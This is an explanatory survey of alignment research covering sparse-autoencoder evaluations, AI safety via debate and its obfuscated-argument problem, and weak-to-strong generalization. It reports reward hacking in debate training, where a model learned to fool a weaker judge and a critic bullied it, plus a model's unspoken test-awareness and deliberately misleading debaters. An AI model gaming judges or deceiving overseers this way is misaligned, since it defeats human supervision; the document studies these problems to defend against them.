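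When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. So a simple SAE can succeed even with 32 features per dimension, and crowding alone does not explain the other designs' poor results. But this setup was unrealistic, because some features of real text are far rarer than others. Real features also tend to occur together. The researchers left this out, and they expect it to make recovery harder.

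They then checked whether the standard tests on real models could tell a well-trained SAE from a restricted one. They gave the dictionary random directions and required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point during training. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a single feature. They scored slightly higher than ordinary SAEs, 0.73 against 0.72, when the researchers used features to edit facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language people speak there.

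These restricted SAEs could still learn a lot, however. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. But an SAE with completely fixed directions could still match an ordinary one at detecting known concepts, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

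Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of the method itself. That description seems right for the tests on real models. The results on artificial data are stronger evidence against SAEs, because the researchers knew the right answer and most designs did not find it.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs did help in one part of DeepMind's experiment. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and some other formatting differences before running the comparison. The linear probes' success was therefore partly due to SAEs, because the probes might otherwise have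 learned the same accidental patterns.

This suggests using SAEs to look for concepts that people haven't yet identified. People who know which concept they want to detect can collect labelled examples and train a probe on the full activations. An SAE feature is at a disadvantage against that probe because the SAE was trained without those labels and its reconstruction loses some information. But people can't label examples of a concept they haven't identified, so they can't train a probe for it. A list of readable features may then be very useful, even if it is incomplete and some of the features are imprecise.

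Other methods compete with SAEs here too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by looking at the text that a linear probe responded to most strongly. Marks pointed out that searching the training data by meaning had worked well in an auditing game, in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Another commenter on DeepMind's results compared SAEs to older methods for grouping data, and thought it unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that don't require access to a model's activations.

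Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in cases where people know which things they want to tell apart but cannot get data that distinguishes them. One example was distinguishing a mechanism that outputs what people believe from one that outputs what the model believes, which is the difference between ELK's human simulator and its direct translator.

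Marks and his colleagues had tried a simple case, in which a classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They found the features connected with gender and removed them, without using any examples in which gender and profession varied separately. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. One reader doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

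Anthropic has continued to use SAEs to investigate its own models, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe them as a valuable tool for characterizing behaviour that matters for safety. Researchers usually start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying, and look for active features that might explain it, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other conversations. But even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, and many of the features are about grammar or the choice of a particular word.

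To reduce the number of features, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme averaged the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE mostly showed features about numbers, while the averaged one showed a feature related to wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model that compared the two kinds of features chose the averaged ones as the better description of the message 77 percent of the time. However, when it had to pick the right message out of ten, it was correct 74 percent of the time with the averaged features and 95 percent with the ordinary ones.

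In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented another Anthropic method, which uses written descriptions instead of a dictionary. They trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. They used the method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

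Many entrants to the ELK contest had suggested a very similar method, and ARC had objected that a model could hide a code in its words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, but they find the descriptions informative anyway, and they used other methods to confirm what they found in the audit. These results are good evidence that the method helps with current models, but they don't answer ARC's objection about the worst case.

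### Whether networks need untangling

If Nick Cammarata is right that single neurons are mostly readable, much of the original reason for using SAEs disappears. In a 2026 essay, he argues that researchers, including him, misread the early evidence for superposition. He attributes the confusing neurons in older image models largely to flaws in the networks' design and to weak tools. He suggests that most neurons with several apparent meanings began with one and extended it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

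Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter language model have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, likewise concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

The improvement since 2023, from 1.7 to 90 percent, is partly due to a change of measure, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. Nanda's other worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Knowing what each neuron responds to would not reveal this. The same worry applies to SAE features, and Bricken and colleagues had said much the same about them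 in 2023.

### Where DeepMind and Anthropic stand

DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now chooses problems on the way to safe advanced AI where its skills give it an advantage over other researchers.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. For most of its history, Lindsey writes, the team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components, which is what SAEs were for. It now concentrates on work that is likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how urgent the safety work has become,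 so the change is weaker evidence against SAEs than DeepMind's decision was.

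## What did the first debate experiments with people reveal, and has the obstacle they found been overcome?

ARC and the interpretability teams hoped to learn what a model knows by examining its activations. Debate is meant to reveal the same knowledge without looking inside the model, by having two AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and in 2019 a team there began testing it with people in place of the AI systems.

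### How debate is supposed to work

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems receive the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards only the winner. After training, developers can use a system's answers without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, try to convince a judge where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports and may have changed their mind after every statement. The debaters leave out nearly everything relevant, such as the beaches. Each only has to answer the other's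 last point, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters choose their replies well, that path is evidence about which answer the whole tree supports.

Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues think this has to be tested in each setting, but they also had a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system supplies an answer and the judge only checks it, the judge can settle the questions in NP, where a correct "yes" can be backed by evidence that is quick to check. With a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can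 answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

For example, a judge might want to know how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge has time to check whether one number is prime, but not to check a million. Alice states a total for the whole range and one for each half. If her overall total is wrong, her total for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it. Alice can be sure of winning only if she gives the right total at the start.

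Bob has to know which half is wrong every time. Irving and colleagues assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power and described the result as an analogy for what real systems might do.

### Digits, cats and dogs

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake. The debaters were search programs that could try out moves against the judge, so they played almost perfectly.

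The judge recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the judge recognised 48.2 percent of digits from random pixels, and the honest debater won 85.2 percent of games. In these games, the liar had to name a digit at the start. When the liar could instead win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of games with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

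Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal one pixel to the judge. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest debater could then ask why there was no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument would narrow until one pixel settled it. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" if the players knew the game, but they tested this only informally and left proper experiments for later.

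In both games, every disagreement reduced to a single pixel, which the judge could check without expertise.

### Physics for people who don't know physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of OpenAI's team in the second half of 2019. The team wanted to find either debate rules that worked on the hardest questions against the most devious liars, or a clear problem that showed why debate could not work for some kinds of question.

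Team members and contractors played the debaters. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. A typical question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Such questions need little mathematics, but they involve concepts that confuse people who haven't studied physics.

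The first judges were online crowdworkers, who tended to rush. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. So the team stopped collecting judgements for statistical comparison and set a demanding target, which was that judges should pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and that lying should feel like a fundamental disadvantage to everyone involved. The team ran debates mostly among its own members, looked for the reason whenever the liar did well, and changed the rules. This was quick, but the evidence is mainly a series of failures that the team understood well, which is hard to compare with the percentages in later studies.

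### Fixing the rules

In the early debates, debaters wrote whatever they liked, which let dishonest ones avoid the weak parts of their case by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round was about just one of those objections. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last and narrowest disagreement.

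Liars then began to exploit ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg floating in a tub, the liar argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water than before, or the ice together with its air, which doesn't. The tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more water. The liar could mean the ice alone when the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the debater challenged the overflow.

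The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. If the copies always say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step about overflowing. If their answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy, but for people the team proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or replaying the debate from that point.

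Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to commit to one story, much as naming a digit did in the first experiment. In theory, it also extends the range of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

The team made a different change to deal with misleading framing, where a liar makes several claims that are each true but together suggest a false conclusion, so the honest debater has no false claim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that the team added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could make this question the subject of the next round and explain what was misleading. The team also had debaters argue about which of two answers was better instead of whether a statement was true, because some statements,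 such as "The King of France is bald", are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

Another problem was overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the liar says 99.99 percent. The liar's answer will look better 98 percent of the time, so rewarding whoever wins most often would reward exaggeration. The team instead scored probabilities by their logarithms. The average penalty is about 0.14 bits for the honest debater and 0.27 for the liar, who is penalized heavily in the other 2 percent of cases.

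The team made several smaller changes as well.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| A liar keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | Choosing the subject of the next round costs a debater a small part of their score |
| The honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false | Debaters give the probability of the second claim assuming that the first is true |
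| Crowdworkers judge carelessly | Judges must pass a test of reasoning, and must get at least one easy physics question wrong |
| The debaters aren't sure what the physics question means | Someone who hasn't seen the debate explains it |

### A mistake that nobody can find

The team could not fix the last problem by changing the rules. Beth Barnes ran into an early example while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, a standard law about the pressure of moving fluids, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

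Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It is long, it has a fatal error somewhere, and neither debater knows where the error is. They also describe a way to build one. Suppose the liar has to defend a false conclusion F. The liar picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

F is false, so exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, it is the first claim, and if A is true, it is the second. If neither debater knows whether A is true, the honest debater knows that one claim is false but can only guess which. The liar can then defend each claim with two more, built in a similar way so that exactly one of the four new claims is false.

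After ten rounds of splitting, the argument rests on 1,024 small claims, of which 1,023 are true. The honest debater has to choose one of two claims to challenge in each round, and has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false one. Otherwise the judge examines a true claim and the liar wins. The honest debater could ask for more debates, but would need about 2,400 for a 90 percent chance of finding the false claim, which is more work than checking all 1,024 claims.

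Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half finished. Many of those steps were ones where a single mistake would have ruined the whole argument. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would claim about an obfuscated one. Checking individual claims will rarely show the judge who is right, because all the claims in the sound argument are true and so are almost all the claims in the obfuscated one.

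One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems and sensing that an approach will get messy. The expert can be right to trust that feeling but unable to justify it step by step to someone without the same experience.

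Irving and others had already pointed out years earlier that debate might fail if good play took too much computation. The experiments showed that people could often construct such arguments in ordinary language and make them look like honest ones. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. However, they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the mistakes, so the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

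### What it did to the team's hopes

Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for iterated amplification, another method Christiano had developed for supervising AI systems on tasks people can't judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the replies. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes said debate is closely related to this method, since both involve an implicit tree of questions and answers. In amplification, people would work through the tree from the bottom up, whereas a debate follows a single path down it.

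In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question into parts, some of which the model can't answer. For example, a quick test can prove that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Someone could split the question of whether it has factors into whether it has any below some value X and whether it has any above X. The model might consider "no" quite likely for each, and the person would then falsely conclude that the number has no factors. Barnes wrote in a reply to a reader that people can't always tell such a tree of questions from a good one without examining all of it.

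Barnes and Christiano expected less of debate after the experiments, though they gave no probability, before or after, that it would work. They had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument people could follow step by step, even if the argument was far too long for anyone to read, but they came to call this hope "overly optimistic". With realistic debaters, they thought people could trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the judge may also use random choices when checking a proof. They had gone from expecting debate to verify exponentially long proofs to expecting it to verify roughly those that a debater could write out in full.

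They thought debate might still help with arguments that are too long for an unaided person, if the arguments are short enough for debaters to find a single mistake or robust enough to hold despite a few. But they thought many important decisions could not be based on such arguments, and that they would now learn more from theory or experiments with AI systems than from further experiments with people. Their stated aim was for models to honestly tell people everything the models know. A year later, Christiano and two colleagues made that aim the subject of ARC's report on ELK.

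### What the theorists recovered

Theorists then looked for rules that would work for debaters with limited computing power. The first such protocol, presented by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, allows honest debaters to win with a realistic amount of computation. Roughly, the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole chain of reasoning in steps a person could check. This requirement removes the problem of mistakes the debaters can't find, but it excludes cases where an expert knows the answer by a shortcut and could never write out the full argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the problems the protocol solves as a limited class.

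In 2025 Brown-Cohen and others introduced prover-estimator debate, which covers more cases. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the estimator doesn't have to locate the mistake. The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, it also has two weaknesses: it holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what the prover does.

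Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, removed both weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because most of the 99 published papers on the subject correctly support it, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her, even if he doesn't know in advance which papers fail to support the claim.

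If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses if he is right. Li and colleagues think this requirement is natural when every step depends on a person's imprecise judgement.

They measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If an argument has d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least

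1/ρᵈ.

With 99 papers at each of three levels and ρ = 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Repeating the debate a few hundred times makes it very likely that he will catch the lie, while checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 items.

This doesn't help the honest debater with the argument of 1,024 claims. Each of its ten levels consists of two claims that must both be true, so the sensitivity is 2, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a black box, by asking questions and receiving answers. All earlier theory on debate had treated human judgement this way. To do substantially better, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge.

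The pessimism of 2020 has held up for fragile arguments, and there is now a proof of why they are difficult. Barnes and Christiano had suspected that robust arguments would be an exception, and theorists have since shown how to debate those. The remaining disagreement is about how much robust arguments can cover. A judge who penalises every fragile argument will reject some sound ones, including long proofs in which each step is essential. Li and colleagues think people should be suspicious of fragile arguments anyway, whereas Barnes and Christiano expected many important decisions to depend on them.

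### When debate helps people

Other groups then tested whether debate helps people at all, and the first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and a follow-up study, judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story, usually science fiction. In the first study, 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to look at the story. Some also saw short quotations from it, and some saw the quotations with a written argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further.

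One possible reason was that the two writers had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also selected 16 of the better judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and quotations alone, and 72.2 percent of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

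A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a much better result with questions from the same collection. Most of the 19 participants were experienced competitive debaters. The judges never saw the story and relied on the debaters' arguments and on short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. They could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. They were right in 84 percent of 154 debates, not far below the 92.5 percent that Michael and colleagues thought possible given that some questions were flawed.

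Access to the story probably explains much of the difference. Parrish's judges could look for the answer themselves, so the arguments helped them less. Michael's judges knew almost nothing at the start, and a good quotation could settle the question. Michael's debaters were also more skilled and could respond to whatever the judge found confusing.

The studies also differed in what they compared debate with. Michael and colleagues used consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 74 percent of consultations, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40 percent of the time. This implies that judges were right about 88 percent of the time when the consultant was honest. If the consultant had lied in one case in ten and the judges had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 85 percent, slightly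 better than with debate. The experiment therefore shows that debate protects people from an expert who lies often, but it is weaker evidence that debate beats advice from a mostly honest one.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert. Judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultations, so debate made no clear difference. GPT-4 was poor at quoting useful evidence, and it argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

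Three years later, models had become much better debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. This was a harder test in one respect than Michael's, whose judges had started without opinions. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, but showed no real change after a consultation, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

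Debate did correct some false beliefs, but 57.6 percent accuracy is not much better than chance. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. Both figures are far below the 90 percent that OpenAI's team had wanted, although the judges were ordinary members of the public reading three short turns from each side.

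None of these studies was a good test of obfuscated arguments. In the reading studies, an honest debater who had read the story could usually find the passage that refuted a lie. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some questions might lead to arguments too complex for the judge, and that cleverer liars might have found strategies that the debaters in their study missed.

### When a weaker model is the judge

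Training a model through debate requires far more judgements than people can supply, so most recent work uses a weaker AI model as the judge. The results resemble those with people. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and others found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges that couldn't see the source text, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no private information. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate's gains over consultancy in that study were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in tasks with hidden text, and consultancy may look artificially bad if the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

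The judge's ability also matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy in code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was capable enough. In Carro's experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent when the researchers gave it no prior belief. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, so a judge that weak might have done better without hearing the arguments.

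In all of these experiments, researchers had finished models debate. The 2018 proposal was to train models by debate, which is a harder test because debaters will learn to exploit any weakness in the judge that helps them win. A 2023 attempt at this training did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success.

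A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash at Google DeepMind to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. In the debate version, one copy of the model, Alice, proposed a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

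Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training with an answer key gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training Alice alone and training with the answer key. The lack of a later decline is more important than the small gain of two points, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on a task without an answer key.

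Kenton and colleagues call their results "a positive update on the feasibility of debate", but don't quantify the update. The success depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, his critiques grew longer, and he soon won almost every debate whether or not Alice was right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They can tolerate some of this because after training they keep only Alice's first answer. But they worry that the limit also prevents Bob from explaining subtle mistakes.

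This obstacle differs from the one Barnes and Christiano found. Bob was winning because the judge was gullible, not because Alice couldn't find a mistake in a long argument. Solutions to competition problems are also short enough for Bob to read in full, and he is as capable as Alice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an opponent can reduce reward hacking on problems like these, but it provides very little evidence about arguments with one mistake hidden among a thousand steps.

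Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to testing a remedy for obfuscated arguments. They trained language models under the rules of prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts with answers they could check. Although they carefully designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, they found that the incentives were misaligned.

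## What did the first weak-to-strong study show, and how has its message held up?

Researchers working on debate want to improve the judgements that people train a model on. Even if those judgements stay flawed, a strong model trained on them might still learn what its supervisors meant without copying their mistakes. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI published the first large experiment to test this possibility. Its lead author, Collin Burns, had earlier developed contrast-consistent search.

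### A small model in place of a person

In 2023 nobody had a model far more capable than people, so researchers could not directly test human supervision of one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisors and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model.

The team began with pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained for a particular task. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small model on half of the examples for a task, using the correct answers. This weak supervisor then labelled the other half, making many mistakes. The team fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, only on these labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also fine-tuned a fresh copy of it on correct answers and used that copy's accuracy as the ceiling.

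Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the student reaches 75 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as a student trained on correct answers would have a PGR of 1.

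A score of 0 was a real possibility, because training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large pretrained model already has many relevant abilities. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably judge, at least roughly, whether a piece of code does what the user asked for. The supervisor then only has to show it which judgement people want, rather than teach it to judge code.

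### Language tasks, chess and chatbot replies

The team used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors on 22 public sets of yes-or-no language questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. Even when the supervisor was tiny, students recovered more than 20 percent of the performance gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The share recovered increased with the size of the student. This was encouraging, because the gap between people and the models they supervise is likely to widen.

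The trend was the opposite in chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Students recovered over 40 percent of it when they were not much larger than their supervisors, but almost none when the supervisor was very small.

Some of these students also did worse than the same model had before fine-tuning, since its pretraining data already included many chess games. The PGR doesn't show this, because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor solves 20 percent of puzzles, the large model solves 45 percent before fine-tuning and 40 percent afterwards, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The PGR is a respectable 0.33, even though training on the supervisor's labels made the model worse at the puzzles.

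The third task was reward modelling. Companies train a reward model to predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. With the preference data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. This task is the closest of the three to what developers do when they align a model, so I would give it more weight than the chess puzzles or any single set of language questions.

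### Letting the student disagree

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

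Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own opinion. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when f matches the value it is compared with, and α sets the weight on f̂. Minimizing this loss is the same as training the student towards the mixture (1 − α)w + αf̂.

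Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3, so it changes its answer to no. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, and the student keeps its answer. The team started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the student relied on the supervisor at first. They also set the cutoff for rounding so that half the examples in each batch counted as yes, because about half the correct answers were yes.

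With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. GPT-4, trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model, performed close to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), puts its performance a little lower, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When the student was small, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

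The method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, and the formula includes no check for that. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) is about the opposite case, in which a strong model becomes confidently wrong on the examples that the weak model can't judge. A confidence loss could make such errors worse.

Other remedies helped with the other tasks, but no method worked on all three. In chess, the team trained a slightly larger model on the supervisor's labels, used it to label examples for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This raised the PGR considerably, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred, added 10 to 20 points to the PGR. Also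 stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR to between 30 and 40 percent.

### Two conclusions and a grants programme

Burns and colleagues concluded that plain fine-tuning on human judgements will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They also concluded that researchers could already improve on it by experiment, and called rapid progress "more tractable than ever". They offered their methods as proofs of concept and didn't recommend deploying them. Their optimism was therefore mainly about being able to run useful experiments, and they gave no probability that the approach would eventually work.

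On the same day, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, graduate students and others working on the alignment of superhuman AI, and said it was especially keen to fund weak-to-strong generalization. The grants show that the company was hopeful, but they don't show how outside researchers judged the results.

### Was the experiment too easy?

The team listed two important ways in which its experiment might be easier than the real problem.

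A superhuman model may find people's mistakes easier to copy than those of a small language model. Language models get a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong, but none predicting a small model's errors. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but with human supervisors the trend could reverse. The student would then become what the Alignment Research Center calls a human simulator.

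Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this worry by adding the weak model's answer to the text of every question, so the student could copy its supervisor just by reading. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

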